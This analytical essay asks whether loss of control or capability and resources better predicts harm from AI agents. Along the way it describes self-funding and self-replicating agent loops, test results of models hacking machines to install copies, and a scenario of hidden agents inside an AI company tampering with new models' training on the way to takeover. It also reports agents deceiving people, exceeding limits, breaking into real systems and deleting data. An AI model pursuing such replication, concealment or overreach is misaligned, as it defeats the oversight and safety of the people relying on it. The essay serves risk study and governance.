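In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent might keep itself running without a sponsor. They think it would need three loops, for earning money, copying itself and adapting.

In the earning loop, the agent does paid work or trades, collects the money in a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls, and uses it to pay for its own operation. It can support itself if

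E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is its costs over the same period. The costs include running the model, renting computers, paying for tools and transactions, and the money wasted on failed attempts. An agent that has only this loop is still easy to stop, because it depends on a particular host or account. Whoever shuts that down stops the agent, however much money it has.

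In the copying loop, once the agent has a surplus, it rents more computers and starts copies of itself, which can also earn money and make copies. The line of copies survives if new ones start faster than people shut the old ones down. Qu and colleagues write this as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where each λ is a rate.

The adapting loop lets the agent respond when websites change their rules, profitable work runs out, or defenders learn what to look for. The agent tracks its profits and bans, proposes changes to its methods or code, tests them, and reverses any that worsen its results.

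The first agents with all three loops might have owners. Qu and colleagues expect early versions to share their income with the developer, who could hinder them by withdrawing money from a common wallet. The developer would have some power to stop the agents but would lose income by using it, so a regulator could not assume that an agent with an owner would stop growing.

An agent can also steal resources instead of earning them. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a 2025 study by researchers linked with Alibaba, which reported that an experimental agent got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Such theft would make the first loop easier to start, but it would also give the computers' owners a reason to look for the agent.

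### Whether agents can pay their way

So far, AI agents have mostly failed to earn money. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of projects to an acceptable standard. In a more direct test in 2026, METR, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 four days of internet access and $5,000, and told it to make as much money as possible. It made nothing across four runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

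80,000 Hours also describes how another organisation, Andon Labs, put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. None of the six OpenLife agents covered its costs either.

Some results are more favorable to the idea that an agent could support itself. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also note that one recent model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent that matched both figures would roughly break even, but the figures come from different systems, and the blogging income might not last.

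Breaking even is also much easier than growing. To double its resources every 30 days, an agent would have to earn about 2.3 percent a day after costs, and very few honest businesses sustain that for a year. It might do better for a while through fraud or speculation, as the original Spore.fun agent did with its meme coin.

Newer models have overtaken the ones in these tests, so the failures are weaker evidence about 2027 than about early 2026. The reasons for the failures may persist longer. To earn a living, an agent has to choose its own work, judge what customers want and notice when a plan isn't working, and small errors can build up over weeks. Qu and colleagues add that agents that modify themselves sometimes lose abilities they had.

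### How much compute an ownerless agent could hold

AI researchers argued about this in 2024, when agents could do much less. Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people worried about AI were paying too little attention to agents that could copy themselves and adapt. The post called for a nonproliferation treaty and suggested that the world was approaching a point of no return.

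Critics in the forum discussion that followed thought such agents would stay small. The agents would have to hide from people trying to shut them down while keeping up with AI companies that had far more compute. If they spent millions of dollars, police and cloud providers would be more likely to notice. Companies running similar agents legally would also compete for the same work, pushing prices down towards the cost of compute and leaving an ownerless agent with little profit.

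Others replied that chips capable of running AI models were spread around the world and poorly tracked, and that many small groups of agents could be as hard to eliminate as an insurgency. But one of the most detailed defences of this view explicitly did not claim that rogue agents could get even 5 percent of the world's AI chips. Someone else suggested that agents good at hacking might seize most of the computers on the internet, but gave little reason to think the agents could keep them.

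The two sides were partly arguing about different quantities. An agent can be very hard to eliminate (a long T) but barely grow (a g near zero). Such an agent would be a persistent nuisance, more like a computer virus than a rival to an AI company. The two sides also disagreed about what would happen if governments paused AI development. Some feared that ownerless agents would keep improving during the pause, while others thought that a world able to enforce a pause could also restrict those agents.

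Copying has since become much more practical. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the US group Palisade Research told agents to break into vulnerable computers and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for the older Opus 4. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent, and GPT-5 in none.

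Min (2026) explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen, an Alibaba model, instead of copying themselves, because their own model files are not public. A strong model that can only spread a weaker one adds more agents, but they are less capable than it is. Qwen models did copy themselves, with success rates of up to 33 percent. In one run, a Qwen model given a single prompt spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

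Palisade also built a simulator that starts from its measured success rates and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that the simulation produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which means doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers describe this as an upper limit. They had deliberately made the target computers easy to break into and told the agents which ones to attack. Outside experts quoted by Live Science point out that moving a large model across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Each copy also needs powerful hardware that most computers lack.

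The tests therefore weaken one objection from 2024, that agents couldn't manage the copying, but they leave the objection about compute mostly intact, and it may even become stronger. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, says that OpenAI and Anthropic will own most of the world's compute from 2028. If so, an agent outside those companies would have to use the compute that was left, while an agent hidden inside one would be close to a very large supply.

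### Noticing a problem and ending it

How long harm lasts depends on how quickly someone notices it, decides to act, and shuts down every copy of the agent that could continue it. An off switch speeds up only the last step. OpenAI had one throughout the Hugging Face attack but didn't know it needed to use it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

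More capable agents can lengthen all three parts. If an agent has made working copies elsewhere, shutting down one computer is not enough to stop it. At Hugging Face, the agents' programs could restart themselves across 11 machines, according to a passage from the company's technical report that Patel reads out.

Agents may also make the evidence less reliable. Investigators of a large incident have too many records to read themselves, so they use AI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the outside investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of their analysis, misleading them, but could not rule it out. A company that isn't sure what happened may wait before shutting down a system it depends on, or may shut down the wrong one.

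More copies are harder to hide, though. Suppose each copy has a 0.5 percent chance of attracting attention on any day. A single copy would have about an even chance of going unnoticed for four and a half months, but if the chances are independent, 1,000 copies would have a 99 percent chance of being noticed within a day. If all the copies hide in the same way and it works, 1,000 might be only slightly more conspicuous than one, at least until someone notices the electricity use or the bill.

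### Unauthorised deployments inside AI companies

In May 2026, METR published a study of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

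An agent that takes extra compute is probably trying to finish its task. Developers train agents to finish tasks with limited compute, so an agent facing a very hard task might take more. METR found that agents often deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

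To test the defences, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model. 80,000 Hours reports that he found weaknesses that might let an agent run roughly one extra copy of a frontier model. He estimated that an agent attempting anything significant would be caught within days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take so many actions. The agents also had poor judgement about secrecy. Rein compiled 16 plans that would work and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

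If his estimate is right, such a deployment belongs in the table's first column, where it hardly matters how fast the agent's resources grow. But METR's reassuring conclusion applies to a company that is actively investigating, and a company needs a reason to start investigating. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff looked into a security alert about its agents and let the test continue. METR expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

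### Cotra's argument that a hidden deployment could grow

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, predicted that the strongest agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months (by about the end of February 2027), according to Platformer. She also said the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

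On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she explains how a small deployment might grow. It could begin with 100 to 10,000 hidden agents using a small share of a company's compute. The company trains new models every few weeks, and the agents could recruit each one or tamper with its training to make it loyal to them. Each generation would be better at protecting and enlarging the group. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its research and security work to AI, until the group effectively controlled the company and its models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the group could also acquire physical power.

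This version of the growth argument doesn't need the earning loop, the least successful of the three. The company would pay for the electricity, chips and research without knowing that the hidden agents were using some of them. Cotra thinks such agents are more dangerous than ownerless agents elsewhere because an employee's level of access would put a huge pool of compute within their reach.

She also thinks a company could easily miss them, because it would already have a vast number of agents doing work people had asked for and making plenty of careless mistakes. An investigator who found a strange error would probably assume it was another of those mistakes.

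Her six-month forecast covers only the ability to take the first step toward a takeover. Some readers thought she was forecasting the takeover itself and objected that no plausible means of one would exist by then. The later steps are much less certain. As an invented example, if there were five steps and each had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 17 percent chance.

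A more serious doubt is whether the July agents would have wanted to survive after the test. They were trying to pass it, had fixed budgets and thought very little about people. Cotra replies that they eagerly gathered anything that might help with their projects, and that extra agents would have been very useful to them. Agents might create a hidden group to help them cheat, and that group might gradually start working to preserve itself. This is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen.

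The evidence on secrecy is mixed as well. Another set of OpenAI agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in mid-July. They were so conspicuous on July 19 that security staff shut them down quickly. Cotra suspects they were careless because they had no reason to expect anyone to be watching, and that the same models could have been quieter. Patel thinks the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting deployment inside OpenAI that month, but he doubts they did, because the consequences would be obvious by now. This is a good reason to doubt a large deployment, but a small, quiet one could have gone unnoticed.

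Patel suspects that AI may not start rapidly improving itself until the 2030s. Cotra agrees that slower progress would give people more chances to find a hidden group, but she isn't confident that they would. Her forecast also allows for a company greatly improving its security, which would make even the first step harder. She makes a good case for searching for small deployments now, but a weaker one for expecting any of them to take over a company.

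### When an agent's resources can grow

Whether the agent is inside a company or outside, growth depends on how fast it gains and loses resources. Let a be the rate at which it acquires them, s the rate at which it uses them up, and d the rate at which people take them away by closing accounts, recovering money or shutting down copies. Each is a fraction of its current resources per day. Then

g = a − s − d,

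and its resources grow only if a is greater than s + d.

Partial control can be enough to end an agent's growth. An agent that adds 5 percent to its resources each day, uses 2 percent and loses 0.7 percent to defenders grows by 2.3 percent a day, so it doubles every 30 days, as in the example. If the defenders remove 4 percent a day instead, it shrinks by 1 percent a day, even though they haven't found all of it.

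Capability mostly affects a, the rate at which an agent gains resources, although a skilled agent may also waste less and be harder to remove. Control mostly affects d, the rate at which people take its resources away. If an agent is too unskilled to replace what it spends, its resources shrink even when d is zero, so losing control of it does little to increase its future resources. Losing control matters far more once the agent can earn, steal or divert resources faster than it spends them and faster than people can take them away.

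## Testing the two predictors against each other

A simple model puts control on the same scale as capability and resources. Let p be the chance that an agent begins some harmful activity, r the harm it then does per day, and T the number of days until the activity ends. Then

expected harm = p × r × T.

Capability, resources and reach mainly determine r. Control mainly affects T and, when the harm would be accidental, p. An operator who wants to do harm can raise p to nearly 1. Daily harm is constant in the model, so it doesn't cover agents whose resources grow.

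The four agents in this table are imaginary, and all their numbers are inventions for the sake of illustration.

| Agent | Control status | p | r | T | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Controlled | 0.01 | $1,000 | 1 day | $10 |
| Criminal's hacking agent | Controlled | 1 | $50,000 | 30 days | $1.5 million |
| Ownerless agent with little money | Uncontrolled | 0.05 | $50 | 200 days | $500 |
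| Escaped frontier agents | Uncontrolled | 0.05 | $1 million | 5 days | $250,000 |

The criminal could switch off the hacking agent at any time but doesn't want to, so its T is how long other people take to stop it.

Across the four agents, r varies 20,000-fold, T 200-fold and p 100-fold. Because these factors are multiplied together, the one that varies most can change the result most, so capability and resources dominate. A forecaster who knew only r would identify the two agents with the highest expected harm but rank them in the wrong order. Knowing only whether each agent was controlled would help very little, because the controlled agents include both the least and the most harmful. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of the largest figure, r alone accounts for about 56 percent of the variation in expected harm and control status for about 1 percent.

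The weak thesis is true for agents like these, but the result depends heavily on which agents are in the table. Leaving out misuse, for example, would remove the criminal's agent and make control look like a much better predictor of harm.

### When every agent is equally powerful

Now suppose that every agent could do $1 million of harm a day, so r is the same for all of them. A controlled agent with a p of 0.01 and a T of one day has an expected harm of $10,000. An uncontrolled agent with a p of 0.05 and a T of 30 days has an expected harm of $1.5 million, which is 150 times as much, entirely because its p and T are higher.

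Statisticians call this range restriction, meaning that a factor predicts little within a group where it hardly varies. For example, age predicts how well children read across a whole primary school, but not nearly as well within one class, where the children are all about the same age. Growing older still helps each of them read better.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if r is unrelated to the other factors. Let s be the spread of r among the agents and v the combined spread of p and T, both as standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The share of the variation in harm that r explains is

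s² / (s² + v²).

If s is 1.5 and v is 0.75, r explains 80 percent of the variance. Among agents that are much more alike in r, with an s of 0.15 and the same v, it explains about 4 percent. Doubling r would still double the harm in both groups.

Range restriction can also make control look unimportant. A company that supervises all its agents equally well would find that control status explained none of the differences in harm between them. This finding would not show that the company could safely stop supervising them.

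### Why the factors cannot be cleanly separated

In the model, r is independent of p and T, but capability can itself cause loss of control. Li, Fung and colleagues argue in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) that people become less able to monitor, understand and correct agents as those agents gain skill and tools. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that traces loss of control to dangerous capabilities and often recommends limiting them.

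If that is right, comparing only agents with the same control status hides part of capability's effect. Suppose a strong agent's expected harm is ten times a weak one's, both when people control them ($10,000 against $1,000) and when they don't ($1.5 million against $150,000). Suppose too that people lose control of one weak agent in 1,000 and one strong agent in ten. Overall expected harm is then about $1,150 for the weak agent and $159,000 for the strong one, nearly 140 times as much. An analyst who held control fixed would find only a tenfold difference.

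Someone deciding whether to release the strong agent needs the larger figure, because releasing it risks losing control of it. The smaller figure is for forecasting what an agent will do while it remains under control. The difference between the two isn't due to capability alone, since the extra harm would not happen if people kept control.

Owners also tend to give more money and access to agents they can supervise. For example, a bank's closely watched agents might each be able to do $1 million of harm a day, and its unwatched agents about $6,700. With the values of p and T from the last example, both groups would have an expected harm of $10,000. The bank's records would show no relation between control and harm, even though withdrawing supervision from the powerful agents would multiply their expected harm by 150.

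A dataset also cannot test control as a predictor if its definition of an accident or a harm includes loss of control. Two conventions in Barrett and colleagues' work would create this problem. The safety engineering method they use treats an accident as the result of a system leaving its safe limits because control has failed. They also describe a view that losing control of an AI is a harm in itself, whatever happens next.

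### Anthropic's review and the search for a base rate

A real comparison would start from base rates, or how often agents of a given kind do harm. A base rate requires a full count of harmful events, a count of the occasions when they could have happened, and some reason to think future occasions will be similar. Most reports of AI incidents include only an incomplete count of harmful events.

Anthropic has come closer than most to testing the two predictors against each other. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude accessed real organisations' systems without permission. Claude was doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into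 a machine and retrieve hidden information. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. With so few events, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. In September, Anthropic disclosed that its search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The review also did not cover other organisations' tests of the same models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

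The denominator is a bigger problem. BTW Media argues that the figure of 141,006 runs describes the scope of a review and doesn't give a general failure rate, because the runs differed in model, test and configuration. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, so the rate across these transcripts is about one in 69 million. This rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006, although nothing about Claude had changed.

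The rate of harmful behavior can be very high when it is measured over a narrow set of situations. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In its version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All these rates can be correct because they cover different models or situations.

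The incidents all came from exercises in which Claude was told to attack something, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released versions. They therefore don't show how often Claude will break into someone's computer during ordinary work, such as preparing a company's accounts. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, which seems reasonable for break-ins. But agents in ordinary use often have real files and working passwords from the start, so a low rate of break-ins would not imply a low rate of accidental deletions or mistaken payments.

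The incidents are also weak evidence about which predictor is better. Anthropic says real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner, so supervision was presumably about equally weak in all the runs. Capability did not determine the outcome either. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran the episode from various points, the same model usually carried on, so it may have stopped only by chance.

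### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect AI incidents more widely. The AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report, has nearly 1,700 entries, many of which do not involve AI agents. For example, entry 1,697 concerns a former police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her romantic partners. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the initiative's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 of the database's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity.

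For *Scheming in the wild*, a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 3.4 million posts from X with screenshots or links to conversations. They used language models to find posts with credible evidence that an AI had acted against someone's wishes or hidden what it was doing. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

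| Source | Control | Capability and resources | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Whether a person or an AI caused the incident, and whether on purpose | No listed measure | A score for each kind of harm |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Whether the AI defied someone's wishes or hid its actions | The model's name | A score from 0 to 6 |
| METR | How much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent | The model's name | No separate score |

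None of these sources has the data needed to compare the two predictors. The MIT tracker's categories for cause come closest to control status, but they don't show whether anybody could have stopped the system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents with a human cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that were intentional. These increases may have little to do with agents, since about half of the reported incidents now involve systems that generate images, video or voices, so they may not be evidence that controlled agents do most of the harm.

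Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied scheming, the hidden pursuit of goals that an AI's users or developers don't share, so they excluded cases where a person had deliberately produced the bad behaviour. This suited their purpose, but it removed cases like the criminal's hacking agent. Control status hardly varies among the remaining cases, so the dataset can't be used to test whether control predicts harm.

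The study is more informative about access. Most of the harms were minor or easy to reverse, and the worse ones tended to involve agents with access to something valuable. One coding agent deleted a live system containing two and a half years of students' work. Another agent, controlling a cryptocurrency fund, sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suspect that poor understanding explains the worst cases better than scheming does, and they expect severity to rise as people entrust agents with more. This fits the view that resources and reach determine r, and it also suggests that too little skill can raise p.

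METR's scores measure how far an agent escaped oversight, but not how much damage it did. An agent that stole a worthless file and hid the theft well could score higher than one that openly wiped a hospital's records.

Even when a database scores harm, the scores are unreliable. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers separately rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If that figure is a fair measure of the ratings' reliability, a true correlation of 0.8 between capability and harm would appear as about 0.45. Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) estimates from spot checks that the tracker's automated severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's for about a fifth of incidents.

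Random errors would weaken both predictors about equally. It would be worse if reviewers rated incidents as more harmful because an agent sounded "rogue", since that would make control look more important than it is.

The recorded cause of an incident can also go out of date. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the Claude incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests. This matches Anthropic's first account, in which the company blamed operational failures more than the models. The entry doesn't reflect Anthropic's September assessment, in which the company put more weight on the models' recklessness and their readiness to explain away signs that their targets were real.

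### Which incidents become public

The number of reported incidents depends on three things at once. As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain, it mixes how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. In symbols,

reports = exposure × harm per use × share reported.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) starts from the same three factors and proposes correcting the counts for reporting delays, media attention and growth in use.

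These corrections can change the conclusion. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month of their study as in the first, while posts that seemed to describe such behaviour rose 1.7-fold. If people's readiness to report incidents also rose 1.7-fold, a 2.9-fold increase in the use of agents would explain the rest of the rise in incidents, even if no agent had become more dangerous. A single story can also attract many posts, and 112 of the 895 credible posts were about one agent that had deleted a user's emails.

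The Loss of Control Observatory, which receives British government funding, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Publicity after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21 probably made people more likely to notice and report strange behaviour, though agents may also have behaved worse that month.

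Researchers can estimate a denominator if they have enough outside information. Mengesha and colleagues did so for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Drawing largely on figures from OpenAI, they estimate that conversations with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Total harm increased, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent.

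The same method failed for cyberattacks, because attackers don't announce what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. This leaves a serious gap in the comparison, since attacks are the main way controlled agents do great harm.

For uncontrolled agents, much of the evidence comes from AI companies' own disclosures. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the intrusions, so a database built from victims' reports would have missed them. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's documents about its models and the other three from an OpenAI blog post, so a company that published nothing would have looked safer. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating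 tens of thousands of episodes, far more than the public knew about.

New laws may not fix this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's reporting law and the one that takes effect in New York in 2027 apply to only a handful of frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, but don't require public disclosure. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents people build with them. They cite a June demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which such models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If only the leading companies report, nearly every recorded loss of control will involve a highly capable agent, and nobody will be able to separate the effects of the two factors.

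News coverage introduces a subtler bias. An incident can make the news because it did a lot of damage or because an AI acted on its own. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was reported although it did almost no harm, but a criminal's use of an agent that did equally little harm would probably not have been. A database built from news reports would then contain many trivial incidents with uncontrolled agents and mostly serious ones with controlled agents, and this selection alone would make loss of control seem to reduce harm.

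### The absence of catastrophe

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophes among their 698 incidents. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents people were using in early 2026, but it leaves a large part of expected harm unmeasured. Suppose agents cause 1,000 recorded incidents a year at an average cost of $10,000, or $10 million in total. A 1 percent annual chance of a $10 billion catastrophe would add an expected cost of $100 million a year, ten times as much. A predictor could therefore do very well on the recorded incidents and still predict most of the expected harm poorly.

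The p × r × T model gives some reason to expect capability and resources to matter more for catastrophes. At $1 million a day, an agent would need more than 27 years to do $10 billion of harm, so only an agent with a very high or growing r is likely to do that much. Range restriction applies again among such agents, because r varies less, so p and T matter more.

Near misses could fill part of the gap, as they do in aviation. Investigators could record how much harm an agent's access would have allowed, what stopped the agent, and how close it came to causing that harm. These judgements would be even less reliable than ratings of actual harm, so several people would have to make them independently.

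### What a proper test would need

To build a good dataset, researchers would sample agents before anything had gone wrong, measure the possible predictors for each agent, and then follow each one for a fixed period, such as three months. They would keep all the agents that did no harm in the dataset.

| Factor | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Control | Who directs the agent, what they can see, and how long an unannounced test shutdown takes |
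| Capability | Scores on several standard tests, with the software and compute the agent really uses |
| Resources and reach | Money, compute, accounts and copies, and the systems and people the agent can affect |
| Aims | The task, the operator's verified identity and purpose, and the agent's behaviour in tests when it cannot finish a task honestly |

A single test of behaviour would not be enough. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models consistently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

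The researchers would then record whether harm occurred, how much it cost, how many people it affected, and when it began and ended. The people rating severity should not know whether the agent was controlled. Repeating the measurements every few weeks would show whether capability rose before or after control weakened.

Experiments could separate the factors more cleanly. Researchers could randomly assign strong and weak models to close or loose supervision in sealed test environments, with the same tasks and tools. This would break the link between control and resources that owners create when they give trusted agents more access. But agents may behave differently in a test, and a sealed environment limits how much harm they can do.

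The number of agents a study needs depends on how rare harm is. If 1 percent of controlled agents and 5 percent of uncontrolled ones did serious harm, a study would need about 280 agents in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 29,000 in each. Comparing the total amount of harm in each group could take many more, because a few large incidents would make up most of it.

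With such data, researchers could estimate the three errors that define the strong and weak theses, E(C), E(K,R) and E(C,K,R), by forecasting harm from agents left out of the analysis. They should report results separately for all agents and for the most capable ones, since range restriction could easily reverse the ranking of the predictors.

AI companies already hold much of the information about agents that run on their own systems, and a company can search its records on a large scale, as Anthropic did when it scanned 481 million transcripts. Nobody has comparable records for models that people download and run themselves. Criminals would not volunteer for a study, so researchers would have to find their agents through decoy computers and police investigations, and then estimate how many they had missed. An error in that estimate could change which predictor looks better, because the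 criminal's agent had the highest expected harm of the four agents in the model.

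## What a classification of dangerous agents should combine

Regulators and companies already have to decide which agents to inspect, restrict or shut down, so they can't wait for the data needed to test the predictors properly. Several published schemes could help them. Most measure some of what an agent can do and how closely people supervise it, but few consider what the agent or its operator is trying to achieve, and none directly measures how long it would take to stop the agent.

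### Profiles, permissions and risk tiers

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They give a Waymo self-driving car a 2 for generality, because it can only drive, and a 4 for the rest. With tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gets a 4 for goal complexity and a 3 for the rest. They don't combine the four ratings into one.

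Efficacy comes closest to measuring how much harm an agent could do. It depends on how much control the agent has over its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical, or one the agent can affect only through people. For any agent that can act at all, the ratings match what you would get by adding the two together. An agent with complete control of a video game would get a 3, the same as a robot that can make only small changes in a real factory. The ratings also have no clear place for an agent that breaks into servers, because it acts on a real system without a person or a physical body. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as heuristics and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

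Goal complexity doesn't describe what the goal is, so a plan to poison a reservoir could be as complex as a plan to disinfect it.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme they developed at ExxonMobil. It has five levels of capability and five levels of allowed autonomy. The lowest capability level is a tool that only responds when called, and the highest is a system that could run a whole operation. An agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. Assessors then lower that level until the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the company has to redesign the system.

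Two of the company's systems work below the level they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, and people supervise it because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps oil-field engineers, who have about 20,000 reports a year to review. It could complete tasks itself but only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

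The scheme is useful for a company that wants to use a strong agent but limit its autonomy. However, Zheng and colleagues leave the company's existing review process to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so danger is mostly judged outside the scheme. Allowed autonomy also covers only what the company has authorised. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to work in isolation, and a form recording that rule would have contained nothing about the message board.

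The most detailed scoring rules are in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which is designed for organisations that build their own agents. Assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including human supervision, access to other systems, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. A single 3 makes the agent high risk, as does full autonomy. An agent with no 3s but at least one 2 is medium risk, and one is low risk only if every score is 1.

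Liu and colleagues also average the scores and rate an agent at least medium risk if its average is 1.5 or more. But any agent with that average has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already makes it medium or high risk. The average therefore never changes the tier, which depends almost entirely on the highest single score.

Their examples show why they didn't want to rely on an average. A system that advises doctors or bankers averages only 1.42, but it is high risk because it handles regulated data. The examples also suggest the rules are strict. Of the seven typical agents they score, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low, not even a tool that suggests a programmer's next line of code.

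The scores also depend a lot on the scorer's judgement, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their rubric assigns a 3 for authority to an agent that can fully execute transactions, but they gave a 1 to their example of an agent that handles purchases and payments. A 3 would have moved the agent from medium to high risk.

None of the twelve dimensions covers the agent's skill, its budget or anyone's aims. Organisations fill in the form about themselves, and few would admit to a criminal purpose, so it is understandable that the form leaves out the operator's aims. Omitting the agent's own tendencies is harder to justify, because a well-meaning company's agent can still cheat when it can't complete a task.

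### The European Union's criteria

The EU's AI Act classifies models instead of agents. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, such thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risk, and the Commission can also designate individual models as having systemic risk.

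Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider when it designates a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. According to the copy in DATUREX's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the criteria include the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, tools, and number of business and other users. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

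These criteria cover capability and reach, but not the agent's aims or how long it would take to stop it. Training compute is also a proxy for capability, and a poor guide to how much compute a particular agent can use. Extra compute at run time can partly make up for less training, so an agent that uses a model just below the threshold might outperform one that uses a model just above it. The law also classifies the model rather than the agent, so a spy's agent and a school's homework helper get the same classification if they use the same model.

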